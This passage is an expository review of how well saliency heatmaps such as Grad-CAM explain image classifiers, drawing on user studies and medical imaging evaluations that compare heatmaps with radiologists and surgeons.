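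Two other studies test whether people can recognise the class from its map. Participants in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) named an object from a heatmap and a masked image. The 200 participants in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) saw pictures with at least two objects and chose the class that the heatmap represented. A dominant-class map with a legend would already name the class, so it needs a harder test, such as predicting how the classifier responds when someone covers one of the objects.

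### Heatmaps in medicine

A medical heatmap can point to the wrong place even when the classifier is accurate. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding. A separate group of radiologists marked the point that best represented it, and a corresponding point was taken from each heatmap. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the second group's. It did significantly worse than these radiologists on seven of the ten findings and significantly better on none.

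The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the highest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that the map may be wrong, or the network may have used evidence elsewhere in the image. They drew a separate map for each finding but didn't test whether the maps helped anyone choose between findings.

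*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that measured the benefit of a heatmap separately from that of the AI's prediction. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. When the explanation led surgeons to change their decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

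Studies without this separation can make heatmaps look more useful. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 images and read about 25% faster. But they had already assessed every image without heatmaps, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, doctors also read each X-ray unaided, then immediately again with the heatmap.

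In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, the researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused outside the tumour. Chapagai and colleagues' results on chest X-rays give reason to doubt such a rule, because the heatmap's location separated correct findings from false ones little better than chance. The radiologists had to distinguish phyllodes tumours from fibroadenomas, another kind of breast lump. Evidence for either diagnosis can come from the same tumour, so a heatmap in the right place doesn't show which diagnosis the evidence favours.
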